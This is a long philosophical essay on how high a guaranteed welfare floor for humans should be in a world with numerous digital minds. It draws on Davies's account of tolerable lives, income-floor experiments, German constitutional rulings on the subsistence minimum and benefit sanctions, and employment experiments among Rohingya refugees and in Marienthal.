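Davies also wants a threshold to reflect how people's lives feel to them. He starts from contentment, the standard Frankfurt and Huseby use. For Frankfurt, a contented person may realise she could be better off, but she takes no active interest in getting more. Huseby adds that she must be content for good reason, not because someone has manipulated her.

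This kind of contentment involves judging one's life as a whole, which some severely disabled people can't do. If it requires a positive judgement, they can never be content. If it requires only that someone doesn't wish for more, they count as content even when miserable. Davies therefore adds a simpler kind of contentment, the relaxed and pleasant feeling of having no immediate worries. He thinks a person who often feels this way probably has a good life on her own terms, though the feeling isn't proof.

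Davies then distinguishes between a threshold where people's claims weaken or end and one below which their claims are especially urgent. Contentment could be the first kind of threshold but not the second, because plenty of people are discontented without being in urgent need. He proposes tolerability for the second.

A life can be intolerable, in Hassoun's sense, even if the person survives it. Their situation may crush them by wearing them down emotionally, deadening their enthusiasm or making them wonder whether life is worth it. Evidence of this might include giving up activities they used to enjoy, or putting up with heavy side effects for pain relief. Context also affects what people can tolerate. Many people could bear a pain that they knew would end in thirty seconds, but not the same pain indefinitely. Someone who can't understand that it will end may find even a brief pain intolerable.

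By this standard, the idle woman's situation could be urgent. If years of having nothing to do have deadened her enthusiasm for everything, her life may be intolerable even though she is in excellent physical health. Another woman with the same food and housing might be happy watching birds. A survival floor can therefore leave some people below the lower threshold as well as the upper one, and measuring how much they eat won't identify them.

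It would be even harder to tell which digital minds find their lives intolerable. Davies thinks governments can combine people's own reports with other evidence and reliable generalisations about humans. There are no such generalisations about digital minds yet, and an owner might have trained a mind to say it was fine.

### Expensive tastes and getting used to deprivation

If feelings count, someone who is hard to please might claim a great deal. Davies thinks nobody has any reason to satisfy one kind of expensive taste, the wish to be above others, for example by being rich enough to wield great power over them. So a human who couldn't bear to live among more successful digital minds would have no claim to outrank them. She might still have a claim to a hearing when others make decisions about her life, since that doesn't require anyone to be beneath her.

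Other expensive tastes harm nobody in themselves. Someone might claim to find life intolerable without four foreign holidays a year, or with the heating below 30°C. Davies gives three partial replies:

- Making one expensive life tolerable often means leaving several others intolerable, and there is usually a case for helping the larger number.
- The harder it would be for someone to change her preferences, the stronger her claim.
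- A government can demand better evidence from people who already seem to have everything they need.

The first two replies can conflict when digital minds are involved. Suppose the resources that would make one human's life tolerable could do the same for 100 digital minds. The first reply favours the digital minds. The second may favour the human, because an engineer might be able to edit the minds' preferences quickly, while the human can't easily stop being bored. But it would be strange if a firm could weaken its digital minds' claims just by making their preferences easy to edit. The second reply works best for people who could reasonably change their own preferences, and a mind with no control over the editing can't do that.

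The opposite problem is that people get used to having too little. After twenty idle years, the woman may have stopped missing anything. If contentment were the only test, she would now have enough, and a state could meet its obligations by waiting for people to stop wanting more. Minds designed to be easily satisfied would raise the same problem from the start.

Davies mainly answers that people capable of autonomy need autonomy as well as contentment to have enough, so the contented but idle woman may still fall short. Even if her life is tolerable, she still has claims, though they are less urgent than those of someone who can't bear the same conditions. He adds that adaptation is often healthy. People who become disabled may develop new interests and friendships, and it would be worrying if they never did.

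This is a sensible answer, though it relies on an objective standard to correct the subjective one, and Davies admits he can't say which should take priority when a state can protect only one. He also concedes that his view may reinforce existing inequalities, because privileged people are used to more. In a world with digital minds, this could weaken the case for either floor, because humans who remembered better times might find a survival floor unbearable, while their grandchildren might accept it without complaint.

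### Groups that chose an income floor

Hassoun asks what reasonable and caring people would accept. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer used experiments to try to find out what people would accept if they couldn't favour themselves. John Harsanyi had argued that people who didn't know their own place in society would maximise average well-being, while Rawls thought they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer report presenting versions of both principles to groups of five students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

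The students could also choose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum, or while limiting the gap between richest and poorest. They practised on these yearly household incomes. The class sizes in brackets come from *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), an attempt to repeat the experiment with AI agents.

| Income class | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
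|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (5%) | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high (10%) | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium (50%) | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low (25%) | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low (10%) | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |

Distribution 1 has the highest average income, and Distribution 4 has the highest minimum. Distributions 3 and 4 both meet a floor of $14,000, and Distribution 3 is the choice under that rule because its average is higher. If the gap between the top and bottom incomes is limited to $15,000, the choice is Distribution 2. Moving from Distribution 1 to Distribution 3 raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers the average by $900. Raising the lowest income by another $1,000 lowers the average by a further $1,800, which is four times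 as much per $1,000 gained.

In the basic version, each student ranked the principles, passed a test on them and then made four choices for real money. After each choice, the student drew a slip from a bag to find out her income class, and earned a dollar for every $10,000 of income. The group then discussed the principles, usually for about twenty-five minutes, and voted by secret ballot. If they agreed unanimously, the experimenters paid them according to the principle they chose, again with a random income class for each student. If they couldn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

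Of the 83 groups that had to agree unanimously on a principle, 76 did. The other seven were all in Poland, where the experimenters ended the session at the first deadlock. Among the 81 groups that chose a principle, including some that used majority rule, 78 per cent chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a floor. Ten groups chose to maximise the average without a floor, and one chose Rawls's principle.

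This is impressive support for having some floor, but much weaker evidence about how high to put it. The groups' floors ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year. The average was $10,269 in Manitoba, $10,983 in Maryland and $11,272 in Florida, all slightly above the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer used as a rough poverty line. In Poland it was $19,733. A group's general attitude to redistribution explained 44 per cent of the variation in floors, and adding location raised this to 57 per cent. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that the floor's level resulted from bargaining between people with different values. The practice material may also have influenced the level, since its lowest incomes were between $12,000 and $15,000 and more than half the groups set floors between $10,000 and $14,000.

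The students' reasons mostly concerned survival. They didn't want anyone to starve or go without shelter, but they worried that a high floor would discourage work. One student argued that very poor people can't get the nutrition and education they need to escape poverty, which is closer to Hassoun's view. The worry about work would matter less in an economy run by digital minds, because such an economy would lose little if some humans didn't work. Taxing digital minds heavily to pay for a high floor might still discourage them from working.

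### How far the experiment applies to digital minds

Every member personally preferred the chosen principle in only 20 of the 76 unanimous groups. The other groups compromised. The overall result was fairly robust. Frohlich and Oppenheimer changed the wording, raised the spread of payments and gave some students $40 that they could lose but not add to. None of these changes made a significant difference to the floors, although each comparison involved only a handful of groups. The students' backgrounds didn't predict which principle their group chose either.

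Later researchers have changed the conditions in ways that bear on these findings. Michelbach, Scott and colleagues, in *Doing Rawls Justice*, studied how individuals use several principles of allocation when they must be strictly impartial, without relying on a group to reach a bargain. On one reading of Rawls, people would maximise the position of the worst off because losing the basic goods that anyone needs would be disastrous. The stakes in the original experiment were much smaller, since a student who drew a bad slip might earn 60 cents instead of $1.30. Teng, Wang and Yang built a large penalty for losing basic goods into their experiment.

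Paulo and Pölzler (2020) argue in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* that a widely shared choice made behind a veil of ignorance can be evidence for a moral view if the veil is effective and robust. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students didn't know their future income, but they still knew who they were, and some talked about the high salaries they expected to earn. They also knew that everyone in the imagined society was human.

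To extend the experiment, the students would have to accept that they might turn out to be digital minds. Suppose there is one human for every 9,999 digital minds, and a flourishing floor would give the human 5,000 units of well-being but take one unit from each digital mind. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them would expect to gain half a unit from the chance of being the human and lose almost one from the chance of being a digital mind. If she wanted the highest expected well-being, she would reject the floor. She might accept it as insurance, as most of the student groups did, but they had a 10 per cent chance of landing in the lowest class, while her chance of being the human is only 0.01 per cent.

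She would also have reason to insure herself against becoming a digital mind that an owner deletes after a week. The student groups chose a floor for everybody in their society, so the result supports a shared floor better than one for humans alone. Since they chose only an income, they didn't have to decide whether anyone should have friends, interesting work or a chance to learn.

### Room to develop

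Learning is part of what the idle woman lacks, but "room to develop" can mean several things, which take very different amounts of resources to provide. Education lets her use the capacities she already has, so she might learn to read music, repair engines or follow an argument. Freedom to revise her plans lets her change direction, for example by leaving engineering at fifty to study birds. Enhancement would give her capacities that she and perhaps every other human lack, such as perfect memory or a mind that runs a hundred times faster.

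Hassoun's conditions clearly support some education, because knowledge is on her list and many worthwhile activities require it. There is also a good case for the freedom to change direction. Rawls, quoted by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, describes the capacity for a conception of the good as the capacity to "form, to revise, and rationally to pursue" it. If the woman could choose a plan only once, at eighteen, she would have no real ability to revise it. For that, she would need occasional retraining, some savings or income to live on meanwhile, and enough knowledge of the alternatives to see why she might want one.

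Both have a natural limit. The woman is awake for about sixteen hours a day, so even a private tutor who taught her every waking minute would work only 5,840 hours a year. She can start only so many careers in one lifetime. Digital tutors might also make education very cheap. This part of a floor set at flourishing could therefore take much less from digital minds than its importance to humans suggests.

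Enhancement could remove the limit, because it changes how much she is able to use. With a faster mind, she could take in a century of lessons in a year, and with a longer life she could want far more careers. Each improvement might also make another possible. Suppose the first costs c and every later one costs r times as much as the one before. After n improvements, the total is

c(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹).

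If r is one half, the total never exceeds 2c, however many improvements she has. If r is 1, every improvement adds another c. If r is 2, ten improvements require 1,023c and twenty require more than a million times c. The total needed to guarantee endless enhancement therefore has an upper limit only if the amount needed for each improvement shrinks quickly enough, or if no further improvement is possible beyond some point. Under Hassoun's principle, digital minds would not have to give up their own minimally good lives, but they could still have to give up everything they had above that level.

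A minimally good life might include enhancement, but there is reason to think an ordinary woman isn't deprived just because she can't hold a thousand conversations at once. Humans have lived well without perfect memories, and Davies points out that people must already have certain cognitive capacities in order to value them. He doesn't claim this about every capacity, since someone who can't play the violin may still wish she could. Once the woman had an enhanced mind, she might build her whole life around it. Taking it away would then be a serious loss, so a state that provided one enhancement would probably have to keep paying to maintain it.

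The pressure to enhance could also come from other people. Literacy was once unnecessary for an ordinary life, but an illiterate person now struggles to do many worthwhile things. If digital minds did most of the work and conducted public life at their own speed, an unenhanced person might find it just as hard to take part. Guaranteeing that she could keep up would be extremely expensive if digital minds kept getting faster, because each year's enhancement would be inadequate the next. Digital minds could reduce the cost by slowing down when they dealt with her, or by keeping some activities at a human pace.

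A floor with a definite upper limit could cover education and treatment up to the ordinary human range, although that boundary is hard to draw for ageing, where treatment might gradually turn into a much longer life. It could instead give each person a fixed sum to spend on enhancement or anything else. Or it could protect people's freedom to enhance themselves without funding the enhancement. That last option would take nothing further from digital minds, but only humans who were already rich could make much use of it, and the others might find it hardest to take part in a society of faster minds. Bostrom and Shulman's most generous minimum, which gives everyone the option of becoming more than human, would require much more than this freedom, and they don't say how much more than human a person could ask to become.

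## Germany's constitutional minimum for existence and participation

Germany already has a legally enforceable floor above survival, whereas Hassoun's minimally good life is a philosopher's proposal. Anyone who lives in Germany and can't support herself has a constitutional right to what she needs to stay alive and healthy and to take a small part in social life. Judges and officials have had to answer questions that philosophers can leave open, such as how much it costs to take part, whether the state may cut that amount, and how it should change when other people get richer.

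### A right with two parts

In early 2005, a single adult in western Germany on Hartz IV, the means-tested benefit for people looking for work, got €345 a month plus reasonable rent and heating costs. Adult partners got €311 each, and a child under 14 got €207. Several families sued for more, and the courts hearing their cases asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether these amounts were lawful.

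In its judgment of 9 February (1 BvL 1/09), the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) derived a right to a minimum from two articles of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable, and Article 20 makes the country a social welfare state. The state must therefore supply the means for a dignified life to anyone who can't get them from work, property or other people.

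The right has a physical part, which covers food, clothing, household goods, housing, heating, hygiene and health. It also has a social part, which covers the means to maintain relationships and to participate minimally in social, cultural and political life. The Court included the social part because people "of necessity exist in social relationships".

The woman who is healthy, fed and idle would already have the physical part of this minimum. In Germany she could also claim money for a phone, a bus ticket and perhaps an occasional concert, but not a worthwhile job or an audience for her opinions. The state pays for access to social life and leaves the rest to her, so this floor is above survival but some way below Hassoun's.

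The Court also held that parliament must pass a statute giving each person an enforceable claim to this minimum. Voluntary help from the state or from charities isn't enough, because recipients have no legal right to it. By that standard, humans who lived comfortably on the generosity of digital minds would still lack a guaranteed floor.

The constitution doesn't fix the amount of the minimum, which depends on what people in a society think a dignified life requires and on economic and technical conditions, which the Court said were different in an information society than before. Parliament makes these judgements, with less latitude over the physical part than over the social part. This seems sensible, because it is easier to measure what a body needs than what counts as taking part, but the wider latitude also makes the social part easier to cut.

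Judges check whether the benefit is evidently insufficient and whether parliament calculated it from reliable figures by a plausible method. The €345 benefit passed the first test because it covered at least the physical part of the minimum, and parliament had broad latitude over the rest. It failed the second. A government that feeds and houses people will rarely fail the first test, so the second gives the social part most of its protection.

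### How officials calculate the benefit

Until the early 1990s, German officials drew up a basket of necessary goods and added up the prices. They now start from what people on low incomes actually spend. Every five years, the Federal Statistical Office asks about 60,000 households about their income and spending. To set the 2005 benefit, officials did the following:

1. They ranked single-person households by net income and took the lowest fifth.
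2. They left out households that lived mainly on social assistance. Otherwise a low benefit would have led to low spending, which would then have justified the low benefit.
3. They added up the group's average spending in each category, such as food, clothing, transport and leisure.
4. They deducted spending that other benefits covered or that they considered unnecessary.
5. They adjusted the total from the survey year to the present.

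The Court accepted this method and even saw an advantage over the basket, because officials can look at what people with little money buy instead of guessing which items a person needs to take part in society. Nobody has to copy the average. Someone who spends less than usual on clothes can spend more on her phone, but the total has to be large enough to allow such choices.

The Court objected to the deductions. Officials had subtracted percentages for furs, tailor-made clothes, works of art, sports boats, gliders and tax advice without knowing whether anyone in the poorest fifth bought such things. If poor households spend €30 a month on leisure and none of it on gliders, a 10 per cent deduction for gliders takes away €3 that they spend on something else. The Court called such estimates "random" and held that officials could not make a deduction without good data. It also objected that they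 had left out education entirely, with no explanation.

The children's rate had even less basis. Parliament had set it at 60 per cent of the adult rate without investigating what children need, and the Court remarked that "children are not small adults". A child who can't buy school books or a calculator may lose the chance to support herself later.

The Court's last objection was to the yearly adjustment, which followed the value of state pensions and so depended partly on wages. It said that growth in gross wages reflects prosperity to some extent but can't show how needs have changed. This is consistent with its view that the minimum depends on how developed a society is, if general prosperity raises the minimum only by changing what poor people need to buy. When schools and employers start to expect everyone to have internet access, poor households pay for it, their spending shows up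 in the next survey, and the benefit rises. If all the growth goes to the rich and daily life stays the same, the benefit needn't rise.

Parliament has since narrowed the reference group for single adults to the lowest 15 per cent. Between surveys, it adjusts the benefit by an index in which prices count for 70 per cent and net wages for 30 per cent. If prices rise by 2 per cent and net wages by 4 per cent, the benefit rises by 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6 per cent, so recipients share a little of the growth in wages.

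A single adult gets €563 a month in 2026, plus housing and heating costs. According to *Diese Bürgergeld-Bezieher wird die Sozialreform am härtesten treffen* (2026), an article on the advocacy site Gegen Hartz, the formula would have lowered the payment this year, but a rule protecting existing amounts prevented it.

### Asylum seekers and the social part

In 1993, Germany put asylum seekers on a separate, much lower benefit. By 2012, prices had risen by more than 30 per cent and parliament had never raised the payments. The head of a household got €224.97 a month, while a single adult on ordinary benefits got €346.59 for comparable needs. For personal needs, such as transport, communication, leisure and education, an adult asylum seeker got €40.90, compared with €129.75 in the general system. This item accounted for roughly three-quarters of the gap, so parliament had saved mostly on social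 participation.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) ruled on 18 July, in case 1 BvL 10/10, that the payments to asylum seekers were evidently insufficient. The right to a dignified minimum is a human right, so foreigners living in Germany have it too. The government could not justify lower payments by citing lower living standards in their countries of origin, because the minimum depends on what a dignified life requires in Germany.

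More than two-thirds of recipients had been in Germany for over six years, although the law's defenders had assumed that asylum seekers stayed only briefly and needed less. The Court added that even a short stay wouldn't justify paying for physical needs alone, since people remain social individuals when they move abroad for a while. Parliament may pay a group less only if it can show that the group needs less, and it may not keep benefits below the minimum to discourage others from coming.

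The judgment rests on human dignity, so it isn't clear that a digital mind could rely on it. But its reasoning about groups would apply quite well to a floor covering both humans and digital minds, because it would let the state give less to digital minds that measurably needed less. A state worried about rapid copying might want to keep the digital floor below what existing minds need, so that owners would make fewer new ones. This resembles the policy that the Court rejected and seems objectionable for the same reason, since it would leave existing minds without enough in order to influence other people's decisions.

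German governments have continued to test how far they can cut benefits. In October 2022, the Court struck down a 10 per cent reduction for single adults in shared accommodation, because nobody had shown that strangers who live together save money by sharing household expenses. In 2025, the monthly rate for a single asylum seeker fell from €460 to €441, while the general benefit stayed at €563.

A law of October 2024 went much further for some people whose asylum claims another EU country must handle. Once the authorities have ordered their removal and found that they can leave, they can lose all ordinary support after at most two weeks of bridging benefits. In 2025, several social courts ordered authorities to keep paying for the time being. The government's best argument is that these people could get help by going to the responsible country. That argument fails if the country won't take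 or support them. In the meantime they have to live in Germany, where the 2012 judgment requires a dignified existence from the first day.

### Cutting the minimum to make people cooperate

The benefit also comes with duties, such as applying for jobs and accepting reasonable ones. A trained warehouse clerk told an employer that he didn't want the warehouse job his job centre had found and would rather work in sales. The job centre cut his benefit by 30 per cent. When he then failed to use a voucher for a trial in a sales job, it cut the benefit by 60 per cent.

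In its judgment of 5 November 2019 on his case, 1 BvL 7/16, the Federal Constitutional Court (2019) reviewed three levels of sanction. The benefit for a single adult in the relevant period was €391.

| Sanction | What was left of €391 | The Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for a first breach | €273.70 | Lawful if the job centre can waive it in extreme hardship and end it when the person cooperates |
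| 60% for a second breach within a year | €156.40 | Unconstitutional on the available evidence |
| Everything, including rent, for a further breach | Nothing | Unconstitutional on the available evidence, with an exception for refusing a real job that pays enough to live on |

The evidence on sanctions was mixed. One study found that they made people more than 50 per cent more likely to take up regular work, while others linked them to debt, isolation and homelessness. In *Sanctions imposed on recipients of unemployment benefits to enforce their cooperation obligations* (2019), a summary of its own ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court said that parliament could rely on plausible assumptions for a 30 per cent cut but needed much stronger evidence for a larger one. There was no evidence that milder measures would be less effective than withdrawing benefits entirely.

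The Court held that the minimum can't be divided into a physical core and a less important social margin. The government therefore couldn't defend the cuts by saying that people still had enough to eat, and parliament may not use the money meant for social life to justify a reduction. The ruling differs from theories that protect survival more strongly than everything above it.

Personal needs, the social part of the benefit, made up more than a third of it in the figures from 2012, so a 30 per cent cut is slightly smaller than that part. Someone who has lost 30 per cent can usually keep eating if she stays at home and stops topping up her phone. The Court didn't choose the figure for this reason, but in practice many sanctioned people probably give up social participation to meet their physical needs, although parliament may not make that choice for them.

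An undivided guarantee also gives little guidance when there isn't enough money. Suppose 1,000 people each need 60 units for physical needs and 40 for social ones, but the state has only 70,000 units instead of 100,000. Giving everyone 70 in cash and letting them decide how to spend it would be much better than meeting all the needs of 700 people and leaving 300 with nothing. Most would buy food first. A cash floor can therefore work much like one that gives survival stronger protection, without officials declaring anyone's social life expendable.

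The Court allowed cuts because the state may help people only as a last resort, after they have tried to support themselves. A sanction must therefore help the person get out of need. It can't aim to improve her character, because the Basic Law gives the state no authority to "better" people. Under a flourishing floor that includes room to develop, the state could offer the idle woman a course in engineering, but on the Court's reasoning it couldn't stop her money for refusing it merely because the course would make her more accomplished.

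If digital minds eventually did almost all paid work more cheaply than humans, these duties would lose most of their purpose. A job centre couldn't reasonably punish someone for failing to find work that doesn't exist, and making them do pointless tasks wouldn't reduce their need. The German floor would then become nearly unconditional for humans, even if its principles stayed the same.

For now, Germany is moving the other way. Parliament passed a stricter law on 5 March 2026, and most of it took effect on 1 July. As Schmitt-Roschmann reported in *Mehr Druck, mehr Sanktionen* (2026), the government had hoped for large savings but mainly reorganised the support. The monthly amount stayed the same. According to *Bürgergeld vs. Grundsicherungsgeld* (2026), a breach of duty now leads to a 30 per cent cut for three months, without the smaller first cuts of the previous system. On €563, that is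 €168.90 a month.

Someone who refuses a reasonable job can now lose the whole standard benefit the first time. *Aus Bürgergeld wird Grundsicherungsgeld* (2026) lists the safeguards. The job must really be available, and the sanction can last no more than two months and must end at once if she takes the job. The state pays her rent directly to the landlord, and a nominal benefit of €1 a month can preserve her health insurance. The law also makes an exception for hardship, though according to the article, which is hostile to the reform, this exception hardly matters in practice.

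This rule follows the exception in the 2019 judgment fairly closely. The withdrawal of benefits after three missed appointments looks more vulnerable. The Court didn't rule on missed appointments in 2019, but it allowed total withdrawal because the person could support herself by accepting the job, whereas attending an appointment provides no income.

### A floor that rises with other people's wealth

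German officials measure the social part indirectly, by looking at what poor households buy. The World Bank uses a simpler rule for comparing countries, the societal poverty line. In its current version, in dollars per person per day at 2021 purchasing power, the line is

max($3.00, $1.30 + 0.5 × M),

where M is the median level of consumption (or income) in the country. The $3.00 is the World Bank's extreme-poverty line, the survival floor used earlier. Half the median is 1.70 when M is $3.40, so below that level the $3.00 applies. Above it, the line rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar at the median. A country with a median of $10 has a line of $6.30, and one with a median of $40 has a line of $21.30.

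The World Bank uses this line only to measure poverty, but a state could adopt the same formula as a guarantee. Unlike a fixed $3.00 floor, this one wouldn't shrink much relative to output as the economy grew. If everyone's consumption doubled, $1.30 plus half the median would nearly double too.

Much then depends on who counts towards the median. Suppose five humans consume $10, $20, $40, $60 and $100 a day, and digital minds who consume $2,000 each are added to the population. The last column shows the average spending of the poorest fifth, which is a simple version of the German method with no deductions or exclusions.

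| Digital minds counted with the five humans | Median | Floor on the World Bank's formula | Average spending of the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 | $21.30 | $10 |
| 10 | $2,000 | $1,001.30 | $23.33 |
| 20 | $2,000 | $1,001.30 | $46 |
| 50 | $2,000 | $1,001.30 | $1,111.82 |

If only humans count, two of the five are below the floor of $21.30, and together they need $12.60 a day. Ten digital minds could pay this by giving up $1.26 each, or about 0.06 per cent of their consumption. If the digital minds count as well, even the richest human is far below the floor. Taking money from the digital minds lowers the median, which lowers the floor somewhat. Every human reaches the floor when each digital mind has about $1,618 and each human about $810. Each digital mind has then given up 19 per cent of its consumption, around 300 times as much as when only humans count.

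The poorest-fifth method is much less sensitive at first. With ten digital minds, the poorest fifth is the three poorest humans, and with twenty it is all five humans. The result jumps only when humans make up less than a fifth of the population, because the reference group then has to include digital minds. A state that expected digital minds to multiply would need to decide beforehand whether to keep measuring human spending separately.

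Very frugal digital minds would instead lower the median, and with it any relative floor. Under the World Bank's formula, the humans' floor could fall from $21.30 to $3.00 but no further. A company could cause this just by making enough such minds.

### Whether to peg human standing to digital wealth

The best argument for counting digital minds is that taking part in a society costs more when its other members are rich. Adam Smith observed that a day labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the ancient Greeks and Romans had managed well without linen. If digital minds came to hold most of the wealth, they might set the standard for how people communicate, study or bring a case to court. A human with $21.30 a day could be well fed and still unable to afford the tools that everyone else took for granted. Rich digital minds might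 also buy political influence, and a wide wealth gap could then damage her standing even if her daily needs were met.

The burden on each digital mind is also smaller if digital minds greatly outnumber humans. With 5,000 digital minds at $2,000 a day and the same five humans, bringing each human up to the floor of roughly $1,000 a day takes less than a dollar a day from each digital mind, or about 0.05 per cent of its income. A high relative floor is still expensive when digital minds are rich but not very numerous.

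But the formula assumes that all spending by others raises the cost of taking part, which is doubtful for digital minds. Much of their consumption might be electricity and hardware to run their own thoughts. If a digital mind doubled its spending to think twice as fast about pure mathematics, a human wouldn't need another $1,000 a day to keep up with her friends. But she might need help to take part in local politics if the digital mind ran the local council at that speed.

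Money may not secure her standing in that case either. She could have half the median income and still find that nobody waits for her reply. A vote, a right to a hearing and meetings at human speed would do more for her, and limits on political spending would address the buying of influence more directly. These protections could burden digital minds, especially if they delayed decisions that digital minds urgently needed, but she would need them even with a larger payment.

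A floor that rises when humans have lost nothing is also odd. Suppose the digital minds discover a cheap source of energy that only they can use, and their consumption doubles. Under the World Bank's formula, each human's claim would rise from about $1,000 to about $2,000 a day, although her life would not have changed. An egalitarian could defend the increase as a fair share of the new wealth, but it's harder to defend as part of what a person needs to have enough.

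The German approach handles this case better, provided the reference group stays human, because digital wealth then raises the floor only if it changes what people on low incomes have to buy. One weakness is that the survey misses needs that poor households can't afford to meet. If taking part in public life came to require a device that cost $500 a day, the poorest humans would go without it, and the survey would show no new need. Officials would have to notice that a whole group had dropped out of public life and had not simply chosen to spend less.

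The method also works only if enough people are poor but support themselves. If digital minds did nearly all the work, most humans might live on the guaranteed benefit. Officials would exclude them from the survey to avoid circular reasoning, and the only humans left might be rich owners of land and hardware, whose spending would be a poor guide to anyone's minimum. Officials could go back to a basket of goods, which the Court regards as equally legitimate. They would then have to decide what belongs in it, for instance whether a person who wants to follow politics needs an assistant fast enough to tell her what the digital minds are debating.

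## Work and cash compared in a refugee camp

Germany's constitutional minimum includes money for social life, but it doesn't give people anything to do. Anyone who wants the floor to include meaningful activity has to show that lacking it matters and that money can't make up for the lack. This is hard to show by comparing people with and without jobs, because those with jobs usually have more money, and depression makes it harder to find and keep a job. An experiment among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh avoided both problems by giving some people a job and others the same money for doing almost nothing. After two months, the workers' mental health had improved much more than that of the other group.

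### Eight weeks of counting neighbours

About 780,000 Rohingya fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in late 2017 and settled in camps in southern Bangladesh, where they have no legal right to work. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, recruited 745 of them, aged 18 to 45 and about 30 per cent women. None had worked in the previous two weeks, and 78 per cent qualified as depressed on a standard questionnaire.

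The researchers chose five people in each of 149 blocks of the camps and assigned whole blocks at random to one of three groups.

| Group | People | What they did each week | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 165 | A five-minute survey | 50 taka ($0.60) |
| Cash | 165 | The same survey | 450 taka ($5.30) |
| Work | 415 | The survey and about three days of part-time work | 450 taka on average |

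The researchers estimated that 450 taka at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week. To earn it, workers walked around their block four times a day and recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing by making marks under pictures of activities such as napping, praying and fetching water. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them that aid organisations needed better information about camp life to plan their services. Staff checked the sheets and could withhold pay for careless work.

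The main outcome was an index of seven measures. The table shows each group's improvement over the control group in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.24 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile.

| Measure | Work | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Less depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
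| Less stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Sociability | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Sense of control | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Sense of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Combined index | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The cash group's gain on the combined index could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the work and cash groups is unlikely to be. For comparison, a year of weekly counselling for mothers in the same camps reduced depression by 0.15 standard deviations. Workers also reported 0.8 more healthy days a month than the control group and did better on memory and arithmetic tests.

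Still, 84 per cent of the control group were depressed at the end of the experiment, and work lowered that figure by only ten percentage points, so about three-quarters of the workers were depressed too. Counting neighbours was much better than having no job, but it was nowhere near enough for a flourishing life.

Cash raised life satisfaction almost as much as work did. If having enough means being content with what one has, as Frankfurt thought, cash may have provided most of what people needed. But work added something that cash didn't if having enough means not being worn down by life, as in Davies's account of a tolerable life.

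### Working for nothing

After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers a surprise extra week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept, using a method that rewards honest answers. About 70 per cent were willing to work for nothing. The researchers then offered these people a fee for answering a short survey instead. When the fee was 200 taka, roughly what the average refugee had in savings, about 55 per cent of all the workers still preferred the unpaid job. The abstract of the published article by Hussam and colleagues gives 66 per cent as the share willing to forgo cash to work for free. On any of these figures, most workers valued the job for more than its pay, at least for a week.

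The researchers had told the workers that there would be no more jobs, and a certificate of participation, given to a random half of the blocks, made no difference to workers' well-being. Both facts are evidence against the explanation that workers hoped the job would lead to other work. Workers might have exaggerated their happiness to please an employer, but that is less likely to explain the unpaid week, which took real effort, or the better test scores.

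It is less clear why the job helped. People who had been idle for more of the day beforehand gained no more than anyone else, so relief from boredom doesn't seem to explain it. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than the cash group. Their well-being fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation for each day since they had last worked, which suggests that doing the work mattered, not just having the job title.

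The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Men felt more valuable when they worked and, if anything, less valuable when they only received cash. Among women, work and cash reduced depression by similar amounts (0.12 and 0.09 standard deviations). Only about 220 women took part, all with their husbands' permission, so the experiment can't establish that men and women differ. But if work helped men mainly because their community expects men to earn a living, it might help much less in a society where nobody has to.

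### The job guarantee in Marienthal

Marienthal, a settlement in Austria, lost its only large factory in the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the unemployed residents and classified them as unbroken, resigned, desperate or apathetic. One woman said she missed the factory for more than the money: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". Jahoda later argued that people need structured time, social contact, a shared purpose, a recognised place in society and regular activity, all of which a job can provide. But the original study had no comparison group, and the residents had lost their wages along with their work.

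From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, put the first 62 people into similar pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. Both groups began with about eight weeks of training. Some participants then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise that did carpentry, gardening and renovation. Participants were free to decline a job, but none who were offered one after the training did.

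In February 2021, when only the early group had started work, its members had an average income of €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting. Kasy and Lehner also scored both groups from 0 to 1 on the benefits Jahoda had described and on freedom from financial strain. In the table, p is the probability of a gain at least as large as the one observed if the programme had no effect.

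| Outcome | Still waiting | Early group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of work, overall | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.001 |
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.003 |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.029 |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.057 |
| Social interaction | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.123 |
| Shared purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.157 |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.173 |
| Social inclusion (a separate measure) | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.083 |

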